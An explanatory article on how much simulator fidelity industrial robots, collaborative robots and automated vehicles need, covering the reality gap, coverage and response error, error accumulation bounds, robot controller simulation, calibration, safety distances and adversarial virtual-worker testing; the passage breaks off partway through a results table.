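# How the environment determines the simulator fidelity that robots and road vehicles need

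## What a simulator has to reproduce, and why the environment matters

In robotics and driving, a simulator is a program that calculates how a machine and the things around it will move and what the machine's sensors will register. Engineers use simulators to train and test robots and self-driving vehicles before the machines operate near people. A simulator's fidelity is how accurately it reproduces chosen properties of the real system and its surroundings, so it can be high for one property and low for another. For example, a simulator can reproduce the path of a robot arm to a tenth of a millimetre but give its paint the wrong shade of grey, which matters only if a camera has to find the arm.

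Engineers use simulation mostly because it is cheaper and safer than physical testing. A crash in a simulator injures nobody, engineers can repeat it exactly, and modern graphics processors can run thousands of simulated robots at once, as *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes. For road vehicles, demonstrating safety by driving alone is hardly feasible. *Exiting the Simulation* (Chakra, 2022), a survey of driving simulators, cites an estimate that an automated vehicle would have to cover hundreds of millions of miles, and on some assumptions hundreds of billions.

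No simulator is exact, and how much error it can have without misleading its users depends largely on where the machine will work. An industrial robot that repeats one weld behind a fence meets nearly the same situation all day. A robotaxi meets rain, roadworks, ambulances and children, in combinations that nobody listed beforehand. A robot arm that pushes a plug into a socket works at a bench that hardly changes, but the scraping of the plug against the socket is very hard to calculate.

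### The parts of a simulator

Every simulator needs geometry, meaning the shapes and positions of the robot, the bench, the road and the buildings. To save computing time, most simulators keep a detailed shape for drawing pictures and a much coarser one for working out whether two objects touch. The coarse shape of a mug may fill in the hole of its handle, which would prevent a simulated robot from hanging the mug on a hook.

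A simulator computes motion in small time steps. At each step it adds up the forces on every body and calculates new speeds and positions. Shorter steps give more accurate results but take longer to compute. The simulator also needs a model of the motors. Most simulators treat a motor as delivering the commanded torque instantly, but a real motor lags, its gears have play, and its battery voltage sags under load.

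Contact is harder to simulate than free motion. When two real objects press together, they deform, friction changes with sliding speed, and the surfaces may stick, slip and separate within a fraction of a second. Simulators approximate this with a few contact points, or with imaginary springs and dampers between the bodies. Aljalbout and colleagues attribute unstable grasps and spurious internal forces to these approximations.

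A simulator must also produce what the sensors would register. It draws an image for each camera, and for lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) it casts rays from the sensor until they hit something. Simulators tend to omit small physical effects, such as lens flare or how a lidar return depends on the surface's material and angle. Many also add the same amount of random noise to every reading, although real noise changes with temperature, motion and light.

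A simulator also has to reproduce other people and vehicles. Aljalbout and colleagues report that simulators typically represent humans as simplified agents with predefined movements and basic reactions to the robot. A simulated worker may walk the same line every time, while a real worker stops to look at the robot, comes back for a dropped glove, or learns after a week how close they can stand.

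The last part, which involves no physics, is the set of situations the simulator presents, such as junctions, rain and pedestrians stepping out from behind vans, and how often it presents each one. A simulator that models tyres and cameras perfectly but contains only dry roads can show how a vehicle performs on dry roads, but not on wet ones.

Engineers use the simulator to run a policy, the learned rule by which a robot or vehicle chooses its next action from what it senses. For example, a self-driving car's policy takes in an image of brake lights ahead and applies the brakes. A simulation is closed-loop if the system's actions change what it senses next. When the simulated car brakes, the car in front looks further away in the next image than it would have otherwise. Replaying a recording is not closed-loop, because the recorded car ahead keeps approaching as it did on the day, however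 hard the software brakes.

Programmers do not have to write all these parts by hand. A world model, which is a learned model that predicts or generates what the system would sense next, can serve as a simulator. Given an image of a street from a car's camera and a command to turn left, a world model generates the frames that the camera would record during the turn, even though nobody has specified the shape of the street or the grip of the tyres.

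### The reality gap and its two kinds of mistake

The reality gap is the difference between what happens in simulation and what happens in the corresponding real situation. If a simulated car stops 20 metres after braking and the real car needs 23 metres on the same road, the gap in stopping distance is three metres. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition and also describes the two mistakes called false confidence and false alarm.

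A simulator with inaccurate physics can still give accurate results. Aljalbout and colleagues call the difference between the simulated and real environments the reality gap, and the difference between a policy's average scores in the two the performance gap. For example, if a simulator got the friction of a factory floor wrong by half, an arm bolted to a bench would still score the same in both environments. Aljalbout and colleagues conclude that exact replication is not achievable, and not necessary if the policy is robust to the remaining differences. One way to make it robust is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's settings at random during training so that the policy does not depend on any one of them. A walking robot might train on a floor whose grip changes with every attempt, because its designers do not know the grip of the floor it will meet.

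For safety, the gap matters around hazards. A hazard is a potential source of harm to people, such as a moving arm within a worker's reach. The arm is a hazard even if it never strikes anyone, and a safety test in simulation is meant to estimate how often it would.

Such a test can go wrong in two ways. In a case of false confidence, the simulator shows no failure where the real system fails, which exposes people to the failure. If the simulated camera never suffers from glare, for example, the simulated car may see every cyclist at sunset while the real car misses one. In a case of false alarm, the simulator shows a failure that does not occur in reality. For example, coarse collision shapes may overlap, so that the program reports that the arm has struck a fixture which the real arm clears by a centimetre. False alarms waste engineers' time and may lead them to change something that worked.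 Both errors are familiar in practice. *Software Engineering for Robotics* (Le Goues, Elbaum and colleagues, 2024) is the report of a workshop of 53 researchers, practitioners and officials. According to the report, the reality gap at least partly explains why faults turn up in the field after extensive simulation, why faults found in simulation often fail to appear in the field, and why field testing remains the standard by which roboticists judge everything else.

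Training a policy in a simulator makes the simulator more likely to overstate the policy's performance. A learning program searches for whatever earns a high score, so it will find simulator errors that raise its score as readily as it finds good technique. If simulated fingers can sink slightly into an object, the policy may learn a grip that depends on this. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy trained this way can be dangerous to the robot and people nearby. So when a policy is tested in the simulator it was trained in, one cannot assume that the simulator's errors are random and will average out over many runs.

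### Variability and complexity

How hard an environment is to simulate depends on its variability and its complexity. Environment variability is how many different situations the system can meet, and how much they differ. Environment complexity is how hard a single situation is to model, because of its physics, its sensor signals or the people in it. Le Goues and colleagues describe both difficulties. They write that developers struggle to anticipate the range of places in which a robot will work, and that friction and slip during contact remain hard to model even in a known place.

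An environment can be high in complexity and low in variability, or the reverse. A robotic hand that manipulates objects at a bench faces little variability but a great deal of complexity. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of force-based grasping, attributes the difficulty to imperfect sensing of the object, the behaviour of real motors and contact between surfaces. All three problems would remain even if the hand only ever handled one object. Carts that roll slowly across the flat floor of a warehouse without people face little complexity but a great deal of variability, because each arrangement of shelves and carts is easy to compute but there are enormously many arrangements. Public roads are high in both properties, and the surroundings of a welding robot behind a fence are low in both.

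The difference between complexity and variability matters to anyone with a fixed budget because they require different work. Engineers can handle complexity by measuring one situation carefully. They weigh the part, measure the friction and the motor's delay, and put the numbers in the model. Handling variability requires observing what happens in many places and how often, and a better friction model doesn't help with that.

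Developers can also reduce variability by restricting the conditions in which a machine operates. An operational design domain is the stated conditions (roads, weather, speeds, times) in which an automated vehicle is meant to work, for example the streets of one district, below 45 miles per hour, without snow. According to Chakra, most leading companies aim for what the Society of Automotive Engineers calls Level 4, at which the vehicle drives itself entirely but only under specific conditions. A fence around an industrial robot also limits the situations the robot can meet, by physically keeping people out. An operational design domain has no such barrier, so a street that satisfies its conditions may still have a mattress lying in it.

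Inside any such boundary, each added condition multiplies the number of possible situations. If a test engineer describes a street scene by weather, time of day and traffic density, with five values for each, there are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 cases. With ten such conditions, there are 5^10 = 9,765,625. At one minute per case, a single computer working in real time would need about eighteen and a half years to run them all, though a thousand computers would finish in a week.

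Estimating risk from the results is therefore a bigger problem than computing time. The engineer has to know how often each of those nearly ten million cases occurs on real roads, and the average case occurs once in ten million scenes. The cases also leave out any condition that nobody thought of. But if most conditions interact little, fewer tests are needed. If harm never depended on more than two conditions at once, such as darkness and rain, it would be enough to test every pair of values, and there are only 1,125 pairs. Engineers learn whether that assumption holds for a given vehicle from its failures.

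### Coverage error and response error

A little arithmetic separates the harm a simulator misses because a situation is absent from the harm it misses because the situation plays out wrongly. Let s stand for a kind of situation. Let P(s) be how often it occurs in reality and Q(s) how often the simulator presents it. Let r(s) be the probability that it ends in harm in reality, and m(s) the probability that it ends in harm in simulation. The real risk is the sum of P(s)r(s) over all situations, and the simulated risk is the sum of Q(s)m(s). Adding and subtracting the sum of Q(s)r(s) gives

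real risk − simulated risk = Σ [P(s) − Q(s)] r(s) + Σ Q(s) [r(s) − m(s)].

The first sum is the coverage error, the part of the error in estimated risk that comes from situations the simulator lacks or presents too often or too rarely. The second is the response error, which comes from situations that play out differently in the simulator than in reality. A positive total means the simulator understates the risk. The formula holds whether P and Q are shares of all situations or rates per mile, as long as both use the same unit.

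Because the difference in response is weighted by Q(s), a situation missing from the simulator, where Q(s) = 0, adds nothing to the response error and counts entirely as a failure of coverage. The total could also be split using P(s) as the weight, but that would require a simulated probability of harm for a situation that never occurred in the simulator.

The two errors can cancel. Imagine that pedestrians step out from behind parked vans in 0.2% of real trips, and that 1% of those cases end in harm. The simulator presents the situation in only 0.1% of trips, but its simulated brakes are too weak, so 2% of its cases end in harm. Suppose further that nothing else ever goes wrong. Then:

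- The real risk is 0.002 × 0.01 = 0.00002 per trip.
- The simulated risk is 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.00002 per trip.
- The coverage error is (0.002 − 0.001) × 0.01 = 0.00001.
- The response error is 0.001 × (0.01 − 0.02) = −0.00001.

The totals agree exactly, even though the simulator is wrong about both the pedestrians and the brakes. If an engineer then corrects only the brakes, the simulated risk falls to 0.00001, half the true value, so a gain in fidelity has made the estimate worse. A new version of the driving software could also upset the balance, because it would change how often each situation ends in harm by different amounts in the simulator and on the road. Errors can also cancel within one of the sums, with harm overstated at junctions and understated on motorways. A matching total is therefore weak evidence that the simulator is accurate unless somebody has compared the situations one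 by one.

A rare situation that is missing from the simulator can still account for most of the risk. Suppose one occurs once per 100,000 miles and kills one person in 1% of cases. It adds 10^-5 × 0.01 = 10^-7 deaths per mile, or ten deaths per 100 million miles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) projects an overall US road death rate of 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles for 2025, so this one omission would add about nine times the national rate. Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) gives the agency's newer national figure of 1.02 for January to June, which would make the multiple nearly ten. The full-year rate is the better comparison because the rate has been lower in the first half of the year than in the second every year since 2014.

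Better simulated physics or cameras would not fix this error, because the simulator never presents the situation. Real driving might reveal it, but a test fleet that covered a million miles would meet the situation about ten times and have a 90% chance of seeing nobody killed by it, so its operators would have to notice the near misses. Situations rarer than once per 100,000 miles can matter too. If 1% of encounters are still fatal, a situation that occurs about once every 900,000 miles would by itself cause deaths at the current death rate.

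### How small errors build up over time

Unlike coverage error, response error can grow while a situation plays out, because in closed loop each step starts from the result of the previous one. A simulated car that sits two centimetres too far left receives a slightly different image, steers slightly differently, and reaches the next junction at a different moment from the real car. Chakra makes the same point about perception, where small errors can end in catastrophic failures of planning and control.

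A limit on a simulator's error at each step also limits the probability that a simulated run differs from a real one. If, from any given state, the simulated probability of any event at the next step differs from the real probability by at most ε, one can pair simulated runs with real runs so that a pair that has agreed so far separates at the next step with probability at most ε. Over H steps, the pair separates with probability at most Hε. For example, with an ε of 0.001, the probability of separating within 200 steps, or twenty seconds of driving at ten decisions per second, is at most 0.2.

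Simple addition slightly overstates the risk, because a pair can separate for the first time only once. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) show that at least a share 1 − ε of the overlap between the real and simulated state distributions survives each step. The difference after H steps is therefore at most 1 − (1 − ε)^H, or 0.181 in the example. This refinement matters more over longer runs. After 2,000 steps, simple addition gives 2, which is useless as a limit on a probability, while the formula gives 0.865.

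These limits also apply to the response error. Harm is one of the events that can occur during a run, so r(s) and m(s) cannot differ by more than the limit for the whole run. But harm is rare, so this limit can be too loose to be useful. If a situation really ends in harm 1% of the time, a limit of 18 percentage points allows the simulated figure to be as high as 19%. To guarantee agreement to within 0.1 percentage points over 200 steps, the discrepancy per step would have to be about 0.000005, which nobody could hope to verify for tyres on a wet road or for a pedestrian's next move.

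The classical result in this area is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh proved and named in 2002 in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. It concerns expected reward, where reward is the score that a learning system collects as it acts. If every transition probability and every average reward in a model is close enough to the true value, then a policy's expected reward over T steps in the model is within a chosen tolerance δ of its expected reward in reality. In their proof, close enough means an error on the order of (δ/(NTG))², where N is the number of states and G is the largest possible reward over the T steps. Other things being equal, ten times as many states require probabilities a hundred times more accurate.

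Later versions compare the whole distribution of next states, which removes N from the formula but not the length of the task. If the reward is at most 1 per step and the rewards contain no error, the usual version limits the difference in total reward to εH(H − 1)/2, or 19.9 out of a possible 200 in the example above. Lobel and Parr reduce this limit to 18.6 and prove that it can go no lower. Their proof uses two worlds whose total rewards differ by that much. In one, a machine in a good state stays there forever. In the other, it has a small chance at each step of falling permanently into a worthless state. A simulated hand that drops its object once in a thousand steps, and cannot pick it up again, would behave like the second world.

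Simulators work better than the formulas suggest, mainly because most machines correct their errors as they move. A car that has drifted two centimetres to the left steers back. Suppose the simulator adds a position error of 0.01 millimetres at every step. If the controller removes a tenth of the accumulated error each time, the total never exceeds 0.1 millimetres. If the motion is unstable and each step enlarges the accumulated error by 2%, the same error per step adds up to about 26 millimetres after 200 steps.

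Only some of the simulator's errors matter. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a form of the lemma in which the error per step is an average over the states that the policy visits in the model. A simulator can be badly wrong about states that the policy never reaches there, provided that the real machine does not reach them either. A robot that repeats one programme visits only a small share of the states its arm could reach, and engineers can take measurements in those states. It is harder to narrow down the states that matter for a vehicle in traffic, because where it ends up depends partly on other people. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that, because the general limit cannot be tightened much further, improvement in learned simulators has to come from what their training penalises.

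### Which parts matter where

An industrial robot works in a cell, the marked or enclosed area around it. The demands on each part of the simulator change roughly as follows between a cell with a closed fence, a cell the robot shares with a worker, and a public road.

| Part of the simulator | Fenced cell | Shared cell | Public road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | High accuracy over a small, fixed space: robot, fixtures, workpiece | The same, plus every place where a hand, arm or head could be | Whole streets, which roadworks and parked vehicles alter from day to day |
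| Motion and motors | Path and timing under the real load | Stopping time and distance above all, since they decide whether the arm reaches the worker | Braking and steering on dry, wet and worn surfaces |
| Contact | Vital for gripping and fitting, minor for spraying or welding | The same, plus the force of the arm against a human body | Grip of tyres on the road; impact forces where the test estimates injuries |
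| Sensors | Often only joint positions and the presence of a part | Detection of the worker, including delays and misses | Cameras, lidar and radar in all the light and weather of the operational design domain |
| People and other vehicles | None while the fence is closed | One or a few trained workers, who may hurry, reach in or stumble | Many strangers, who react to the vehicle and to one another |
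| Set of situations | A short list: the normal cycle, faults, entry for maintenance | Each step of the work combined with the worker's positions and movements | Open-ended, with frequencies that only observation of real traffic can supply |

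## An industrial robot repeating one programme behind a fence

A robot that welds car doors behind a fence follows a programme that lists the positions to reach, the speed of each move and the commands for the tool. The traditional way to write one is to stop production, steer the arm to each position with a hand-held control called a teach pendant, and store the position in the robot's memory. *An Innovative Method for Improvement of Robotic Simulation Cycle Time Accuracy* (Apostolovic, 2003) cites an estimate that programming a plant with seven lines and 36 painting robots this way would take more than a year of downtime.

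Offline programming moves this work into a simulator. Engineers build a model of the cell from design drawings, write the programme and watch the simulated arm run it. The simulator reports collisions and positions that the arm cannot reach. Once the programme runs without either problem, they load it into the real robot. According to *KiloBot* (2024), factories use offline programming extensively for jobs such as welding, coating and milling, but the resulting movements cannot adapt to objects that the robot has to find for itself.

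*Advances in Robotic Simulation Deliver More Bang for the Buck* (Manji, 2000) describes a truck plant that had to reprogramme 30 painting robots for a thicker clear coat. The contractor estimated that teaching the robots by pendant would take up to four months, including four weeks of lost production, and would spoil about 20 trucks. The contractor reported that offline programming took a month and a half, with two weeks of lost production and minor corrections by hand.

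### Why the early simulators got the motion wrong

A robot's programme specifies only some of the positions in a movement. The controller (the computer that drives the motors) calculates a long series of positions in between and sends them to the joints one by one. Each manufacturer calculates these positions in its own way and keeps the method secret. The early simulators therefore used generic motion models, which, as Apostolovic explains, applied the same calculations to every make of robot.

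A small difference in how the controller accelerates the tool can change the timing considerably. Suppose a tool has to travel one metre, with a top speed of 1 metre per second and a maximum acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. If the controller applies full acceleration at once, the tool spends half a second speeding up, half a second at top speed and half a second slowing down, or 1.5 seconds in all. If the controller changes the acceleration gradually, the tool can need a full second to speed up and another to slow down, or 2 seconds in all. A simulator that assumed the first method for a robot that used the second would underestimate the time by a quarter.

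The simulated path can also be wrong. When a controller moves all the joints at once, the tool follows a curve between the programmed positions, and a simulator that calculates the motion differently produces a different curve. The simulated arm may then clear a clamp that the real arm hits, which is a case of false confidence. Programmers had to find such differences on the shop floor and correct the programme by hand, which used up much of the time they had saved.

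Until the early 1990s, simulated robot motion often deviated strongly from real motion, according to *Realistic Robot Simulation (RRS)* by Fraunhofer IPK, the Berlin research institute that managed the project to fix the problem. Engineers first tried to imitate the robots' controllers more closely. Bernhardt and Willnow (2002) write in *Cost Reduction via Accurate Controller Simulation* that the controllers' software was too complex to imitate and that only the original software gave accurate results.

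### Running the manufacturer's own software

Nine carmakers, including BMW, Ford, Renault and Volvo, started the Realistic Robot Simulation project. *Accuracy enhancement in off-line programming for industrial robots* (Bernhardt, Schreck and Willnow, 1994) also lists seven makers of robot controllers and four makers of simulators among the participants. Connecting every controller to every simulator separately would have required 28 connections (7 × 4). With a common interface, each company had to adapt only its own product, for a total of 11 adaptations.

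The participants designed the interface in 1992 and 1993. The robot manufacturer supplies its motion software as a sealed module, so it does not have to reveal its methods, and the simulator operates the module through a fixed set of calls:

1. INITIALIZE creates a copy of the controller's motion software.
2. SET_INITIAL_POSITION tells it where the arm starts.
3. SET_NEXT_TARGET passes it the next position in the programme.
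4. GET_NEXT_STEP returns the next intermediate position. The simulator moves its drawing of the arm there, checks for collisions and repeats the call until the move is complete.
5. TERMINATE removes the copy at the end.

*RRS (Realistic Robot Simulation) In a Nutshell*, by the simulator company Dassault Systèmes, explains that the standard let manufacturers choose which calls to support and in what order, so Dassault still had to write separate connections for different controllers.

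The project aimed to bring simulated joint angles within 0.001 radians of the real ones and motion times within 3%. Apostolovic reports that the finished modules were accurate to within 0.00005 radians and, in some cases, to within 1% for cycle time, the time the robot takes to run its programme once. On an arm that reaches two metres from its base, an error of 0.001 radians in the base joint moves the tool two millimetres, and an error of 0.00005 radians moves it a tenth of a millimetre.

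A later test on a KUKA KR 16-2 welding robot compared both kinds of simulation with the real arm. Engineers followed the tool with a laser tracker, which measures the position of a reflector. The path from the simulator's default motion model differed clearly from the real path, while the path from KUKA's own motion software matched it. But the arm moved at only 150 millimetres per minute, so the test provides little evidence about timing or motion at full speed.

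Most other accuracy figures are vendors' claims. In 2000 the president of a simulation company told Manji that the manufacturers' modules came within 98% of the real robot in cycle time and motion planning. *CSR simulation sets new robot cycle time accuracy standard* (2006) reports a software firm's claim of 3% for cycle times. In the manual section *Tact Time Calculation*, Mitsubishi Electric also gives about ±3% for its own simulator, but only as a rough guide and under correct conditions. The company adds that a real robot can take roughly 3–10% longer than simulated when a programme uses certain demanding functions. The real controller may postpone heavy calculations, a delay the simulator does not reproduce.

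### From motion software to a virtual controller

The first interface covered only motion. A real programme also contains instructions such as "wait until the clamp reports that it has closed", and the simulator still had to imitate those. A 1997 survey of European carmakers identified this as a shortcoming, along with the long wait before new controller features became available in simulation.

The project's second interface, which its members began developing in 1998, therefore runs almost all of the controller's software as a "virtual controller". It can execute the same programme file as the real robot, and according to Dassault Systèmes it accounts for the time the controller takes to interpret instructions and pass signals. This timing matters when two robots take turns in the same space, because one that starts a fraction of a second early may hit the other as it leaves.

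Virtual controllers are now standard products, though not every simulator uses one. ABB's *Closing the ‘Sim-to-Real’ gap* describes a virtual controller that runs the same firmware as its physical controllers. ABB claims about 99% correlation between simulated and real behaviour but does not say which quantities it compared. In the user forum post *360 cycle time may be wrong*, Yu I reported that one ABB robot ran 15% faster in simulation than in reality, and an ABB employee replied that the difference should be only a few per cent. This is a good reason to time a real cycle before relying on a simulated one, although one complaint does not establish how accurate the product is.

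Malik (2025), in *Virtual Robot Controllers for Enhancing Reliability in Industrial Robot Commissioning*, still finds that ordinary simulations tend to be inaccurate in joint position, path and cycle time. He recommends virtual controllers, but each robot needs its own, so a four-robot cell needs four running at once. He connected one to a simulated assembly cell and reports a shorter commissioning time, but he doesn't report measured errors in position or timing. Cost is another obstacle. Apostolovic noted in 2003 that the manufacturers' motion modules were expensive and that a small company with one or two robots had little need for them. The original approach is still an option in RoboDK, which offers add-ins that connect its simulator to manufacturers' motion software (*Realistic Robot Simulation (RRS)*).

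### Repeatability, accuracy and calibration

A virtual controller reproduces the commands the arm receives, but a real arm does not carry them out perfectly. Its links are slightly longer or shorter than in the drawings, its gears have play, and it bends under load and expands as it warms up.

These imperfections affect absolute accuracy much more than repeatability. Repeatability is how closely the arm returns to the same place when given the same command, and absolute accuracy is how close that place is to the programmed coordinates. *A Unified Calibration Framework for High-Accuracy Articulated Robot Kinematics* (2026) measured a KR30-3 arm, for which KUKA gives a repeatability of 0.06 millimetres. The KR 16-2 in the laser-tracker test returned to its positions to within 0.15 millimetres at worst, but those positions were between 0.5 and 2.4 millimetres from the programmed coordinates,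 and running the arm more slowly did not help.

A programmer who teaches positions by pendant never notices the larger error, because they steer the tool until it touches the seam and the robot stores its joint angles. After that, only repeatability matters. An offline programme sends the arm to coordinates it has never moved to, so the whole error appears on the first run.

Calibration reduces this error. Engineers measure the tool's actual position in many poses, then adjust the link lengths and joint offsets in the mathematical model until its predictions match the measurements. In *A novel step-by-step procedure for the kinematic calibration of robots* (2025), a robot touched 209 points on a flat granite plate. The recorded points deviated from a flat plane by up to 0.32 millimetres before calibration and by less than 0.05 millimetres afterwards. This test cannot detect every error, because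 an arm that placed everything a millimetre too far to the left would still record a flat plane. ABB claims that its calibration reduces positioning errors from a typical 8–15 millimetres to about half a millimetre, but it does not say which robots it means, and its starting figure is several times the KUKA arm's error.

Even a perfectly calibrated arm can miss a part that is in the wrong place. *Offline robot programming assisted by task demonstration* (2024) describes a robot that applied adhesive to car windows and welded metal parts. It attributes possible path errors to the alignment of the virtual and real cells, the way the workpieces were held, distortion and the hardware. The parts also vary within their manufacturing tolerances, so a programme that suits one part may be slightly off on the next. A common remedy, according to a reply in the user forum thread *Robot Calibration for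 OffLine Programming*, is to leave the simulated cell at its ideal dimensions and measure the real positions of the tool, workpiece and robot base after loading the programme.

The hoses and cables that run along an arm restrict its movement, but they have no fixed shape to measure, and *Implementation and Evaluation of multimodal input/output channels for task-based industrial robot programming* (2015) notes that they are hard to represent in a simulation. Bernhardt and Willnow warn that engineers make hasty modifications to the cell while getting a new line to work, and that the simulation can become useless if nobody copies these changes back into it.

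### How much clearance is enough

Suppose the simulated arm passes a fixture with 5 millimetres to spare. The real arm may be 1 millimetre out of position, the fixture 2 millimetres, and the path between programmed positions 0.5 millimetres. If all three errors point towards a collision, they add up to

1 + 2 + 0.5 = 3.5 mm,

which leaves 1.5 millimetres of real clearance. Errors from separate causes rarely all reach their limits in the same direction. If they are independent, engineers can combine them as the root of the sum of their squares:

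√(1² + 2² + 0.5²) = √5.25 ≈ 2.3 mm.

This leaves 2.7 millimetres. The arm clears the fixture on either calculation, but if the simulated clearance were 3 millimetres, it would clear the fixture only on the second.

The worst-case sum is the safer choice for a single cell. A fixture bolted down 2 millimetres too close stays there in every cycle, so its error does not average out. The root of the sum of squares describes the total error to expect across many cells whose errors differ.

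The calculation also helps engineers decide what to measure first. Halving the arm's error reduces the combined error only from 2.3 to 2.1 millimetres, while halving the fixture's error reduces it to 1.5. If a generic motion model had misplaced the path by 5 millimetres instead of 0.5, the combined error would be about 5.5 millimetres, which is more than the clearance.

### What happens when somebody opens the gate

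While the gate is closed, there are no people to simulate. A simulation of welding or painting mostly needs accurate geometry, paths and timing, with positions correct to within a few millimetres or better. Engineers can achieve this because they have only one cell to measure, and because a robot with good repeatability will keep repeating a movement once they have corrected it.

But people do enter robot cells to install, adjust, repair and unjam the machines. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) examined severe injury reports to the US workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), for 2015–2022. It identified 54 accidents with stationary robots, which caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. According to OSHA, studies in Sweden and Japan indicate that many robot accidents happen during work such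 as programming, maintenance, testing and setup rather than normal operation. EHS Daily Advisor gives three examples of workers killed by robots, one while installing a robot, one while dealing with a malfunction and one during periodic maintenance.

Accidents also happen during normal operation. In one series of 36 robot injuries in Sweden, 14 happened during normal operation and 15 during repair, programming or setup. But robots spend far more time in normal operation. If repair, programming and setup took up 5% of the robots' time and normal operation the rest, those tasks would have been about twenty times as dangerous per hour.

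A simulation of the normal cycle with the gate closed includes no one in the cell, so any harm to a person who enters results from coverage error. In one fatal accident in the United States, a worker entered the robot's area during automatic operation, for reasons nobody established, and the arm pinned him against a conveyor while making an ordinary programmed move. A simulation of the normal cycle could have reproduced that move to within a tenth of a millimetre without showing any hazard to people.

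A simulation without people can miss dangers in the cell's layout. CDC's *Fatal Accident Summary Report*, on the death of a die-cast operator pinned by a robot, warns that steel posts meant to stop a runaway arm can create gaps in which the arm traps a worker. In a simulation without people, such a post is only an obstacle for the arm to avoid. The report recommends fences with interlocked gates instead of rails. Engineers could use a virtual controller to test how a programme responds when a gate signal changes, but not whether a technician will cut the power before climbing in. Machinery safety rules therefore also require measures such as locking off the power and training workers.

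Accurate simulation can still protect people indirectly. Correcting a programme by hand is one of the jobs that bring people within the arm's reach, and programmers have less reason to go inside the fence if an offline programme works on its first run. Someone still has to enter to install and repair the robot.

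## A robot that shares its cell with a worker

When engineers remove the fence, sensors have to keep the worker and the moving arm apart. A laser scanner monitors an area of floor, a light curtain is a row of beams across an opening, and a sensor mat detects footsteps. Each sends a signal that slows or stops the robot. In the simulated cell of *Learning and planning for optimal synergistic human-robot coordination in manufacturing contexts* (2025), the arm drops to half speed when the worker enters an outer zone and stops when they enter an inner one. Engineers can also limit the arm's speed permanently, so that a collision does little harm.

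Whether these measures work depends on what the worker does, so the simulator now needs a model of a person who may hurry, forget a step, or lean over the scanner's zone to pick up a dropped screw.

### How early the arm has to start stopping

The scanner has to detect a worker early enough for the arm to stop before they reach it. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people, defines the minimum distance. Let v_h be the worker's speed towards the robot and v_r the robot's speed towards the worker. Let T_r be the reaction time of the sensors and controller, T_s the time the arm then needs to stop, and B the distance it travels while braking. The minimum distance is

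S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + allowances.

The arm continues at full speed during the reaction time and then brakes. The worker keeps walking until the arm stops, so the distance they cover is their speed multiplied by the sum of the reaction and braking times. The allowances cover errors in the measured positions and how far a hand can reach into the zone before the sensor detects it.

If the system does not track the worker's speed, the specification assumes 1.6 metres per second. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a stopping time of 0.3 seconds, a robot speed of 1 metre per second and a braking distance of 0.15 metres, the distance before allowances is

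1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) + 1 × 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.89 m.

If the simulator understates the stopping time by 0.1 seconds, the calculated distance is 1.6 × 0.1 = 0.16 metres too short. The error can be larger, because the simulator may also understate how far the arm travels while stopping. If an arm brakes steadily from 1 metre per second in 0.3 seconds, it travels 0.15 metres. A simulator that puts the stopping time at 0.2 seconds would give 0.10 metres, which would bring the total shortfall to 0.21 metres.

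Suppose an engineer puts the edge of the scanner's zone at the shorter distance, 0.73 metres. If the real arm brakes steadily, a worker who walks straight in reaches it about 0.31 seconds after crossing the edge, while it is still moving at about 0.3 metres per second. In the simulator, the arm stops just in time. The simulator's error, which would hardly matter behind a closed fence, therefore creates false confidence here.

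### A virtual worker that provokes accidents

Engineers have to analyse a cell's hazards before it goes into service, and they rely mostly on experience and checklists. Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2020), in *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems*, made a computer search for the hazards instead. The three researchers, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, simulated a cell in which a robot moves parts between two sides of a U-shaped table. Workers could approach through a laser scanner's zone or a light curtain, and fences closed off the rest. The original design stopped the arm before anyone could touch it, so the researchers made three versions with deliberate flaws:

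- The scanner's zone was too narrow, so a worker could lean into the arm's path before it had stopped.
- The robot's elbow stuck out into the maintenance bay, too close to the light curtain.
- Part of the fence was missing, so a worker could lean over the scanner's zone and reach around the remaining part.

The virtual worker was 1.78 metres tall and walked at 1.6 metres per second. It could bend forward by up to 55 degrees and sideways by up to 35. Its arms had the same dimensions as a real test person's, but the simulator did not animate them and only checked whether the robot was within their reach.

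Every 0.2 seconds, the virtual worker combined one of five walking movements with one of six upper-body movements, which gave 30 possible actions. Each trial lasted eight actions, or 1.6 seconds, so there were 30^8 (about 656 billion) possible sequences.

The researchers used Monte Carlo tree search to choose among the action sequences. The program stores the sequences it has tried as a branching tree. At each branch, it either tries a new action or repeats one that has scored well, with a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. Once it reaches a new situation, it picks actions at random until the trial ends, then uses the score to update every branch it passed through. The score was higher when the worker was close to the robot and the robot was moving fast, so the program gradually concentrated on dangerous behaviour.

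The researchers ran each method ten times on each flaw, with up to 200 trials per run. Two versions of the tree search found the flaw in 28 and 29 of 30 runs, while a random search found it in 14. For the narrow scanner zone, the random search needed 167 trials on average, counting each failed run as 200, and the two tree searches needed 70 and 50. The researchers made the task somewhat easier for all three methods by starting the worker at the end of the cell where the flaw was.

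### Six workplaces with hidden flaws

Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021), in *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces*, gave the virtual worker jointed arms that could reach around barriers. They also estimated the force of each collision. A situation now counted as unsafe only if the worker touched the robot and the possible force exceeded the ISO/TS 15066 limit for the part of the body involved.

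To avoid making the test too easy, people who had not worked on the method designed six workplaces, each with one deliberate flaw. The researchers ran each search ten times per workplace, with up to 320 trials per run.

| Flaw in the workplace | Average trials, tree search | Average trials, random search | Runs that missed the flaw (tree / random) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed opening in a screen is too close to the robot's path | 16.3 | 37.4 | 0 / 0 |
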